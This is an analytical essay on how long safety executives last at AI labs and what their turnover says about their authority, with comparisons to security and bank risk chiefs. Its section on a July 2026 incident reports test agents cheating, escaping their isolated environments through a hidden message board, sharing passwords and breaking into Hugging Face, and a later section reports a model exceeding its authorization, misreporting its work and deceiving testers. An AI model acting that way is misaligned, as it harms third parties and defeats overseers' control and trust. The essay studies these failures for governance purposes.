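xAI named Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser when it launched in 2023. He took a symbolic salary of one dollar and no shares. This made him more independent than an employee, but an outside adviser has no staff to run tests and may not hear about a launch in time to object. His role is not a safety executive's post, and he could not have filled the gap that Stark, Mu, Chen and Ba left. It is unclear whether he still advises the company. His work for xAI is also relevant to the Center's criticism of Anthropic in November 2026, because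 the two companies compete.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, says in a lawsuit that he repeatedly told his supervisors the company was neglecting safety, and that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present the problems to its leadership. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported the case in June. These are one side's allegations, and Kim was not a safety executive. But a trial could make public internal messages that show more about how xAI treated warnings from its staff, including some from the months when Mu still led the safety team.

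## How the tenures compare

Safety executives at OpenAI have typically held their posts for about nine months. The company has changed its head of preparedness more often than other kinds of companies have changed the people in similar posts, but the dates do not show that safety posts in general turn over faster than other senior jobs.

The table shows time in post, in whole months, up to early December 2026. A range means a start or end date is uncertain, and "so far" marks a tenure that has not ended. Every appointment was permanent except Jain's. The table omits people whose start dates are too unclear for a useful figure, such as Brundage at OpenAI, Legg and Shah at Google DeepMind, Yue at Meta, and the three safety leads who left xAI.

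| Post | Holder | Start | End | Months | How it ended | Next named holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, head of preparedness | Madry | Oct 2023 | Jul 2024 | 9 | Reassigned | Same month |
| OpenAI, head of preparedness | Candela | Jul 2024 | Mar 2025 | 8 | Reassigned, by his account at his own request | After 10 months |
| OpenAI, head of preparedness | Scandinaro | Feb 2026 | Jul 2026 | 6 | Reassigned | None after 4 months |
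| OpenAI, head of safety systems | Weng | Dec 2023 to May 2024 | Nov 2024 | 6–11 | Resigned | Within weeks |
| OpenAI, head of safety systems | Heidecke | Late 2024 | Jul 2026 | 20 | Left, reason unknown | Same month (interim) |
| OpenAI, head of safety systems | Jain (interim) | Jul 2026 | In post | 5 so far | – | – |
| OpenAI, vice president of research and safety | Glaese | Jul 2026 | In post | 5 so far | – | – |
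| OpenAI, Superalignment co-lead | Leike | Jul 2023 | May 2024 | 10 | Resigned, team disbanded | None |
| OpenAI, Superalignment co-lead | Sutskever | Jul 2023 | Nov 2023 or May 2024 | 5 or 10 | Resigned, team disbanded | None |
| OpenAI, head of alignment | Schulman | May 2024 or later | Aug 2024 | Under 3 | Resigned | After up to 23 months |
| OpenAI, head of mission alignment | Achiam | Sep 2024 | Jan or Feb 2026 | 16 | Team disbanded, reassigned | None |
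| OpenAI, chair of the Safety Advisory Group | Agarwal | Feb 2025 | Feb to Jul 2026 | 12–17 | Unknown | None |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Officer | McCandlish | Sep 2023 | Oct 2024 | 13 | Duties passed to Kaplan | Same month |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Officer | Kaplan | Oct 2024 | In post | 26 so far | – | – |
| Anthropic, alignment research lead | Leike | May 2024 | Unconfirmed | Up to 30 so far | – | – |
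| Anthropic, head of safeguards research | Sharma | About Feb 2025 | Feb 2026 | 12 | Resigned | None |
| Google DeepMind, head of AI safety and alignment | Dragan | Feb 2024 | Unconfirmed | Up to 34 so far | – | – |
| xAI, head of research and safety | Ba | Jul 2023 or later | Feb 2026 | Up to 31 | Resigned | None |

OpenAI accounts for ten of the 13 finished tenures. It named a successor within weeks in only three of those cases, when Madry, Weng and Heidecke left their posts. In five others it has not publicly named a successor, in three cases because it had closed the team.

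### The head of preparedness

The simplest way to measure turnover in a post is to divide the total months it has been filled by the number of departures. At OpenAI, Madry was head of preparedness for nine months, Candela for eight and Scandinaro for six. All three left the post, so the 23 months average about 7.7 per departure.

If Scandinaro is still head of preparedness, he has served ten months so far, which brings the total to 27 months with only two endings. That gives 13.5 months per ending, almost twice the figure if he has left the role.

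The lower figure is much better supported, because OpenAI has publicly disputed only whether the team ended, not whether Scandinaro moved. Even if the team survived, there were still three endings.

Other disagreements over dates matter less. Obsolete says OpenAI established the team in December 2023. If Madry's tenure began then, the total falls to 21 months, or seven months per ending. If Scandinaro's tenure was five months, as The Next Web reports, the original figure falls only from 7.7 months per ending to 7.3.

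The company had a named head for 23 of the roughly 37 months between late October 2023 and early December 2026, or 62% of the time. If Scandinaro never left, the share is 73%. If we instead accept that a committee replaced the head for nine months in 2025 and exclude those months, it is about 82%. Anthropic has had a named Responsible Scaling Officer continuously since September 2023, assuming Kaplan still holds the post.

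Three endings are too few to say how long a head of preparedness can expect to stay in the job. If every holder has the same chance of leaving in any given month, a standard 95% confidence interval for the average tenure runs from about three months to about 37. With two endings in 27 months, it runs from about four months to more than nine years. The assumption of an equal chance is also doubtful, because Candela said he asked to leave, while OpenAI's leadership moved Madry.

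### Why finished tenures are misleading

Averaging only finished tenures can understate how long people hold a post. For Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the only finished tenure is McCandlish's, so the average is 13 months. That leaves out Kaplan's 26 months so far, which are two-thirds of all the time anyone has spent in the post. Counting both men gives 39 months in the post per finished tenure, three times the first figure. The average of finished tenures would also stay at 13 months until Kaplan left, and only then would it rise.

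The distortion is much smaller at OpenAI, because nearly everyone in its rows has already left the post. Its ten finished tenures average between 9.5 and 11 months, depending on how the uncertain dates are resolved. Adding the five months that Jain and Glaese have each served so far, and still dividing by the ten finished tenures, raises the figure to between 10.5 and 12 months. OpenAI's short tenures are therefore mostly real, though the table may miss a few people who have led smaller teams for years with little attention.

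All these posts are also new. Nobody could have finished a four-year tenure in a job created in 2023, so every finished tenure so far would be fairly short even if the companies were excellent at keeping their safety executives. But companies have had chief executives for generations, so many long tenures have had time to end. Russell Reynolds Associates' *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes* gives an average tenure of 7.1 years for chief executives who left in 2025, down from 8.3 in 2021. That average also counts only people who left, but it can include someone who started in 2005.

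Counting departures from a company can also misstate turnover in its safety posts. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* called Heidecke the fifth or sixth senior safety leader to leave OpenAI in two years, "depending on how you count". Such a count leaves out Candela and Scandinaro, who stayed at the company, and could include Madry, who left long after losing his safety post.

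### Other executives at OpenAI

OpenAI's commercial executives have had short tenures too. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, announced in August 2026 that she was leaving after eight months, about as long as Candela led preparedness. Axios reported that OpenAI immediately named Dali Rajic, previously the president of the cybersecurity company Wiz, to replace her. By contrast, nobody has publicly succeeded Scandinaro.

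Brad Lightcap stayed at OpenAI far longer, from 2018 to August 2026, and served as both finance chief and operating chief. He stopped being operating chief in April 2026, when he moved to special projects, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*. It is unclear how long he held each job. If the two took up most of his time at the company, he must have held one of them for around four years, longer than the post of head of preparedness has existed.

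In April, OpenAI divided the oversight of business and operations among Dresser, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon and chief financial officer Sarah Friar instead of naming a new operating chief. Dresser took on most of Lightcap's duties and announced her own departure about four months later. So OpenAI has also broken up a senior commercial job when its holder moved, as it did with preparedness after Candela.

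Illness explains some of the other changes. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, went on medical leave in April and stepped down in July. Kate Rouch, the marketing chief, gave up her job in April to recover from cancer. OpenAI had Gary Briggs ready to fill in and look for a permanent replacement. Average tenure does not distinguish these exits from dismissals or departures over strategy.

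By August 2026, 12 executives had left OpenAI that year, according to a Business Insider count cited by The Next Web. The count cannot show whether safety executives leave more often than other executives, because that comparison also requires the number who stayed.

A fairer test starts with a list drawn up before anyone left, such as the five employees on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. By April 2025, the three safety leaders among them had all lost or left their posts, while the other two, Pachocki and Knight, had kept theirs. If three of the five had lost or left their posts at random, there would be a one in ten chance that they were the three safety leaders. This suggests that safety posts were less stable that year, but five people is a very small sample.

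The leadership changes at OpenAI in the summer of 2024 extended beyond safety. Peter Deng, its vice president of consumer product, left, and Greg Brockman, its president, began a sabbatical. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that only three of the company's 11 founders remained.

In 2026 the commercial side changed at least as much. Axios' April article names seven executives with commercial or product duties besides Altman and the incoming Briggs: Simo, Lightcap, Rouch, Dresser, Brockman, Kwon and Friar. By the end of August, at least four had left their posts or announced plans to. The usual rate is probably lower, because the article was about a reshuffle in which two of the seven were already changing jobs.

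Some long tenures at OpenAI get little coverage. Pachocki was already chief scientist in May 2024 and still had the job in the autumn of 2026, at least 29 months later. Kwon was chief strategy officer in the summer of 2024 and still held that post in April 2026, about 20 months later. Among OpenAI's safety executives, only Heidecke is known to have served that long in one post.

### Security and risk chiefs elsewhere

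Chief information security officers, who protect a company's computers and data, are a useful comparison because they, like safety executives, have to warn colleagues about dangers that could delay a product. Hitch Partners' *2026 Global CISO Leadership Report* (2026) draws on a survey of more than 625 security executives, nearly all in North America, between late 2025 and early 2026. Security chiefs had been in their current jobs for an average of 44 months at public companies and 36 at private ones.

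In Hitch Partners' survey, the average tenure was 28 months at companies with fewer than 500 employees and 47 months at mid-sized ones. Anthropic grew from the first group into the second in less than three years, so neither figure fits it perfectly. Hitch Partners is a recruitment firm, and the executives who answer its survey may not be typical.

The survey measures how long people have served so far, which creates two opposing errors. It over-represents long tenures, because someone who stays for ten years is much more likely to be in the job on the day of the survey than someone who stays for one. It also understates how long people will eventually serve, because their tenures are not over yet. If everyone had the same chance of leaving each month, the two errors would cancel out, and the average tenure so far would equal the average completed tenure. In practice, they probably do not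 cancel exactly.

By the same measure, Kaplan, Jain and Glaese have served an average of 12 months so far in their AI safety posts. With Leike and Dragan included, whose current posts are unconfirmed, the average is at most 20 months. Both figures are well below those for security chiefs, partly because the safety posts are new. Even someone who took one in the autumn of 2023 and never left would have served only about 38 months.

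Two other figures for security chiefs are less useful. *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever* (Hildreth, 2026) gives an average tenure of nine years, from a survey of 662 security chiefs by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search. Most of them had held the role at several organizations, so the nine years almost certainly cover a career, not a single post. Sophos' *2026 CISO report* estimates 18 to 26 months. Sophos, which sells security products, took the range from other industry sources, so it is hard to know what those sources counted.

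The best available figure for chief risk officers at banks is old but covers a clearly defined group. The recruitment firm Second Line Advisors (2018) found that risk chiefs at the 50 largest American bank holding companies had served an average of 3.54 years, or about 42 months, according to American Banker's *Banks seek new blood to fill evolving CRO role*. The average had been 4.1 years a year earlier. It would have risen to 5.1 if nobody had left, so quite a few must have changed jobs within the year. At banks with more than $250 billion in assets, 38% of risk chiefs had been in the role for under a year.

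Silicon Valley Bank also had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, the year before it failed, Banking Dive reported, even though American banks of its size must have one. OpenAI's ten-month gap therefore had a precedent, and no comparable rule required the company to fill its vacancy.

Some other senior jobs turn over faster than these. Chief operating officers at large listed companies have averaged 3.2 years since 2019, according to HRreview's *FTSE 100 COO tenure ‘drops steeply in just one year’*. In Britain's 100 largest listed companies, the figure fell from 4.2 years to 2.7 in about a year, though an average can move a lot when the group is small. Chief data officers in Europe last only 1.9 years, according to DataIQ's *1.9 Years*. Their job, like that of AI safety executives, is fairly new, so they are perhaps the closest match.

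Even by these standards, OpenAI's head of preparedness has changed unusually often, with three departures in the 23 months the post was filled. Security, risk and operating chiefs average roughly 40 months in a job. At that rate, about 0.6 departures would be expected in 23 months, and the chance of three or more would be about 2%. At the faster rate of Europe's chief data officers, the chance would be about 8%. If Scandinaro had never left, there would have been two departures in 27 months. The chance of two or more in that time is about 15% at the 40-month rate, so this would be unremarkable.

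These percentages somewhat overstate the case, because the post attracts attention partly for having changed hands so often. If each of the 12 posts in the table had a 2% chance of looking this unstable through bad luck, there would be about a one-in-five chance that at least one of them would.

Turnover in other safety posts looks more ordinary. OpenAI's head of safety systems post has changed hands twice in 31 to 36 months, which is faster than the rate of one change every 40 months, but chance could easily explain the difference. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer post has changed hands once in 39 months, which matches that rate almost exactly. At Google DeepMind, Dragan's post may not have changed hands since Google created it nearly 34 months ago.

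## What turnover shows about authority

OpenAI's head of preparedness post has changed hands more often than comparable posts at other labs, but the dates alone don't show why. The post may have been weak, or its holders may have had real power and lost the job for using it. Their authority may have passed to committees or research leaders. OpenAI may generally replace senior people quickly, or the holders may have left for their own reasons. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same exit, but each predicts different events before and after it.

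### Five explanations

If a post is weak, the company can leave it empty without much trouble. It keeps releasing models and doesn't hurry to find a successor, and people who leave the post tend to complain that they couldn't get things done. OpenAI's ten months without a head of preparedness fit this pattern well, since the company released GPT-5 and several other important models in that time. Leike's resignation fits too. He argued with OpenAI's leaders for a long time but evidently often lost, and his team didn't get the computing power it wanted. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer fits badly, because the company needs the officer's agreement on important decisions and replaced the first one in the same month.

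If executives lost their posts for using their authority, there should be a conflict shortly before the move, such as a delayed launch or a finding that the chief executive disliked. The company would start the move itself, explain it vaguely and perhaps reduce the next holder's powers. Madry's reassignment partly fits this pattern. OpenAI's leadership moved him without fully explaining why, and the company later dropped the monthly report that had given him a route to the directors. But it did so nine months after he lost the post, and nobody has publicly described a launch that he delayed. Scandinaro lost the post within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, so he might have taken the blame for it or demanded more than the company wanted to give, but no public evidence supports either explanation. The clearest allegation of punishment comes from Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who is suing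 the company, and he was not a safety executive.

If authority moved elsewhere, the company should be about as cautious with the post empty as it was before. One good example is from July 2025, when OpenAI had no head of preparedness and Altman postponed an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, about a week before its planned launch. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), he said the team needed more time to test "high-risk areas". Altman and a research leader, Aidan Clark, explained the delay publicly. The Safety Advisory Group had taken over governance by then and may have asked for the extra tests, or Altman may have decided on his own. Caution was also unusually easy to justify in this case, because OpenAI can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it.

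This explanation is easy to overuse. A company can always say that a committee now has the authority, and outsiders can't check this if they don't know who chairs the committee or what it has refused.

If the whole company turns over quickly, commercial executives should leave about as fast as safety executives, and at OpenAI some have. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reports that Greg Brockman called Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, after eight months to tell her her time at the company was ending. Few jobs matter more than hers at a company preparing to go public, so a short tenure doesn't mean a job is unimportant. But general turnover explains only why people leave, not why OpenAI has twice left preparedness without a head.

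People who leave a role for personal reasons or a better offer usually initiate the change, have something else to go to, and don't dispute the company's account. Candela, who asked to become an intern, is the best example. Weng left to start a company, and Schulman said he wanted to return to research. These reasons can be sincere and still overlap with the first explanation, since an outside offer looks more attractive to someone whose colleagues rarely listen. Departing executives also have good reasons to be polite about why they left.

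No single explanation covers all the cases. The first explanation fits Leike, and the fifth fits Candela. The third is probably the best guess for Scandinaro, because research leaders under Jain took over much of his work. Either of the first two could explain Madry's case, and knowing more about how long he held the role would not settle which.

### Why a removal is ambiguous

Suppose two companies each move their head of preparedness to a research job in July, after nine months in the role. At the first, managers ignored her reports, and nobody objects to the move because nobody depended on her work. At the second, she held up a launch for six weeks, starting in May, and the chief executive doesn't want that to happen again. Both companies announce that she is taking on a bigger role in research. Outsiders who know only her tenure and the announcement can't tell the two cases apart.

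Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider starts out thinking the post is equally likely to be weak or strong. Either way, its head has a 40% chance of losing it within a year, because the company can easily spare the head of a weak post and the head of a strong one makes enemies. When the outsider learns that the company has moved her, the odds are still even, and they stay even if two more heads lose the post in the same way.

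The two chances may not be equal. But estimating them would require a list of strong and weak posts, and outsiders are still trying to find out which posts are strong.

Suppose the outsider learns that the lab delayed a launch in May because the head objected. If half of strong heads cause such a delay in a given year and only 5% of weak ones do, the odds rise to ten to one that the post was strong. A single well-documented delay can therefore be better evidence of authority than a complete list of everyone who has held the job.

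Long tenures have the same weakness as evidence. A safety executive can stay for ten years because the directors protect her, or because everybody ignores her and she is no threat to anyone. Kaplan's 26 months as Responsible Scaling Officer may mean that the post is strong, but may also reflect his position as a co-founder.

### Better signs of authority

Who can remove a safety executive matters more than how often removals happen. If the chief executive can do it alone, the safety executive risks their job with every serious objection, even if the chief executive never makes a threat. OpenAI's board is not known to have voted on moving Madry, Candela or Scandinaro, and Anthropic's policy doesn't specify who appoints or removes its officer. The removal rule is one of the easiest signs of authority for outsiders to check, because a company can publish it.

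Another test of authority is whether a vacancy delays releases. No OpenAI launch is known to have waited for the company to appoint a head of preparedness. At Anthropic, an empty post should in theory hold up any decision that needs the officer's approval, but this has never happened. The test can mislead if a capable deputy fills in, since an important post would then look dispensable. The test works best when the company also says what the deputy may decide.

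Control of staff and computing power shows whether an executive can find out what they need to know. A manager who doesn't want a test can leave the request in a queue until after the launch date, without ever refusing it. By August 2026, safety work at OpenAI was using a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring models for dangerous behavior added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run those models.

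The company was already giving up these resources, whereas its 2023 promise to Superalignment depended on later budgets. The two 20% figures are shares of different totals, so they are not comparable. It is unclear who controls the new allocation. If Jain could raise it to 30% without asking anyone, that would be strong evidence of authority. If research managers set the amount each quarter, they could also cut it once the memory of the attack fades.

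Direct access to the board is useful only if the executive can use it without the chief executive's permission. A regular private meeting with the directors is better than a right to request one, because asking for one after a disagreement looks like an accusation. Madry's monthly report came close to this, but it also went to the chief executive.

The best evidence of authority is a record of a stopped launch that shows who asked for the delay, who objected and who decided. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models in 2026, but neither has published all three details for any of them. Without those details, a company could credit its safety team with a delay it needed anyway because the product wasn't ready.

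### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how little an advisory post can do when a warning doesn't reach the right people. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, working through long tasks by themselves on isolated computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

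Agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. During training, they had already learned to use an internal software download service as a message board and a route to the internet. They shared passwords and methods there, and between July 10 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for solutions to their tasks.

In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board, as well as some forbidden internet access. When the download service crashed on July 4, the leaders who handled the problem didn't know how significant the messages were. The security team rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed. Agents had a new board by July 8. OpenAI noticed the intrusion on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an attack, and connected the two the next day.

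OpenAI had safety executives in place throughout these events. Scandinaro led preparedness and Heidecke led safety systems in May, when the first warnings appeared, but neither is known to have received them. Filling the posts was therefore not enough. Heidecke told staff he was leaving in the same week that the agents rebuilt their message board. The reorganization may have distracted people at a bad moment, but it can't explain why OpenAI failed to act in May and June.

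The two executives may also have had little formal say over these tests. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during internal development, as opposed to release, only at the Critical level. The company had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later found that a newer version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that keeping close track of agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring" (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

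OpenAI has since clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. A severe alert now goes to staff in safety, security and research. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This gives real power to whoever is on duty rather than to a particular executive, which fits the third explanation, that authority has moved away from the senior posts. But OpenAI hasn't published the rule on who may restart a run, and the power to pause matters much less if a research manager can end the pause an hour later.

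### The slowdown and the Astra rating

OpenAI had just rearranged its safety posts when it faced its biggest decision under the Preparedness Framework. Heidecke and Agarwal had left, and Scandinaro had reportedly moved to other work. On the night of August 6, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had Critical cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI announced the next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it was pausing work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

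The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first.

These decisions are evidence against the claim that the reorganization had left nobody able to slow the company down. They slowed OpenAI while it was preparing for a stock market listing and competing with Anthropic, which had insisted days earlier that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI also acted before it was sure of the rating. To avoid the consequences, it could have ordered another month of tests and carried on in the meantime.

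The rating is weaker evidence of the safety team's authority than it appears, because the test results were clear. In expert tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. A safety team needs less influence to report that result than to insist on a high rating when the tests are ambiguous and the launch is a week away.

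OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and it had some evidence. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In another test, based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Still, OpenAI was judging the safeguards of a model it wanted to sell, and the rating delayed Astra by weeks rather than indefinitely.

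None of OpenAI's announcements about the slowdown names a safety executive. The committees and research leaders may have worked as intended, which would support the third explanation. Altman may have made the decisions himself after a frightening month, in which case the safety posts could be as weak as before. Or the attack might have temporarily given some power to an executive who didn't have much. The test will be whether OpenAI makes similar decisions without a recent disaster.

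### A cancelled launch

OpenAI stopped the release of another model four weeks later. On September 28 it confirmed that it had abandoned the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). Jain said the model was less lazy than before but did not quite meet the company's standard for staying within its authorization and telling users what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had also been more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests.

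This is the best-documented case of a stopped launch at OpenAI. The company gave specific safety reasons and announced the decision just before its developer conference, despite the awkward timing. Jain's part in explaining the decision suggests that the safety systems department's findings mattered. Reuters called Jain head of safety systems, again without "interim", so Jain's position may have been firmer by then than in July.

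However, the person who explains a decision may not have made it, and the story doesn't identify who decided. Jain may have recommended the cancellation against strong opposition, or everyone may have agreed immediately. Altman had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower AI development, so cancelling a launch also suited his public position.

The lab also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since a coding assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is a bad product as well as an unsafe one. A product manager with no interest in catastrophic risk might have wanted to do the same. A clearer test of a safety executive's authority would be whether they could hold back a model that customers would love but that could help someone make a biological weapon.

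### Robinson's essay

David Robinson's essay on leaving OpenAI appeared in The Atlantic days after the cancellation. He wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error", which he thought was becoming too dangerous as models grew more capable. According to Deccan Chronicle, he cited OpenAI's failure to prevent its AI from going rogue during testing. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

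Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hardworking. If capable people with good intentions still can't take enough care, appointing a better head of preparedness won't solve the problem. His argument implies that safety should depend less on whether a particular executive has influence at a given time. An engineer at a power plant can shut down a reactor when a reading crosses a set limit, regardless of their relationship with the chief executive.

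Robinson's account deserves considerable weight because he signed it and had written the safety reports for 12 launches. OpenAI staff have also told Wired about pressure to ship. But Robinson led transparency work, so he may not have been present when leadership made its final decisions. His essay is good evidence that launches were rushed, but weaker evidence about who had the power to stop them.

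OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures are relevant, but none directly addresses his complaint about the pace of launches.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI could give up something valuable for safety, which someone who read only Robinson's essay might doubt. But it doesn't refute Robinson, because a company can rush most launches and still stop one that does badly in tests. The slowdown in August is also compatible with trial and error, since OpenAI changed its rules after its models had attacked another company.

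### How banks protect their risk chiefs

Banks have dealt with a similar problem for longer than AI labs have. A chief risk officer has to tell colleagues that a profitable activity is too dangerous, and the people who earn money from it may want a more agreeable officer. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, says in *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) that the board or its risk committee should approve the appointment and dismissal of the chief risk officer. It also says that if the officer loses the post, the bank should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

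The principles are not law, but the European Union has made part of them binding. Under its Capital Requirements Directive of 2013, a bank can't remove its head of risk management without prior approval from the directors who supervise management. The head must also be able to go to those directors directly. A small or simple bank may give the job to a senior person with other duties, but only if this creates no conflict of interest. Kaplan, who is also Anthropic's chief science officer, and Glaese, who runs both research and safety at OpenAI, might find that condition hard to meet.

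If OpenAI had followed the Basel principles in July 2024, its directors would have had to approve Madry's reassignment. The company would have announced the move, rather than letting the news leak through employees, and explained its reasons to a regulator. The directors could still have approved it, but they would have had an occasion to ask Madry whether he had disagreed with Altman about a model, and outsiders would have known from the start that the board was responsible for it.

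A chief executive who can't dismiss a risk officer under such a rule can still cut the officer's staff, leave them out of meetings and wait for them to resign, and a resignation needs nobody's approval. Directors who trust the chief executive may also approve almost anything. The rule works best with a secure budget and regular private meetings with the board.

### What Silicon Valley Bank can and cannot prove

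Silicon Valley Bank lost its chief risk officer in April 2022 and had no permanent replacement for about eight months. It failed in March 2023, after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. American rules required the officer to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, but they did not prevent the vacancy.

The vacancy probably did not cause the failure. The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that the bank had exceeded its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017, when it still had a risk chief. In April 2022 the bank dealt with one such breach by changing the assumptions in its model, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it. A new risk chief might have objected, but the bank already held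 the dangerous bonds.

The vacancy was probably more a symptom of poor risk management than its cause. That makes it useful as a warning sign, but one case isn't enough to judge how reliable the sign is. People study Silicon Valley Bank because it failed. Other banks may have gone eight months without a risk chief and survived, but banks that survive don't get long official reviews. Estimating the sign's reliability would require a list of all such vacancies and what happened afterwards.

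The comparison with AI companies is looser still. A bank can measure much of its interest rate risk in dollars, while OpenAI has to judge from incomplete tests whether a model could help someone attack a hospital. Bank supervisors can demand documents and order changes, while the people who write AI safety frameworks mostly work for the companies that follow them. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank is therefore not proof that OpenAI's vacancies made its models more dangerous, nor are the bank rules proof that board approval would make them safer. But European banks have worked for years under a law that protects risk executives from the chief executive, so a company can provide that protection and still operate normally.

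### The White House accord

The newest commitments by AI companies don't include this protection. On September 29, 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is named after President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, though later reports list SpaceX instead of xAI, which it had taken over. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) described it as "morally binding", meaning no court can enforce it.

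In December the companies agreed that by December 31 each would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

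None of the five dated commitments protects the head of the new safety team from removal. They don't require the team to have a head, set a minimum size for it or give it any power over releases. A company could form a team on December 31, replace its leader in January and still meet every deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic already have several teams that monitor safety, so the first commitment may change little there. It could matter more at SpaceX, since xAI had lost most of its known safety leaders by February.

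The board meeting is the most promising part for a safety executive. If the committee hears from the head of the safety team without the chief executive present, that head would have some of the direct access that European law gives a bank's risk chief. The directors could also ask why the previous head left. But the companies have promised only to "aim" for a meeting by the end of January, and they don't specify in the published commitment who will attend.
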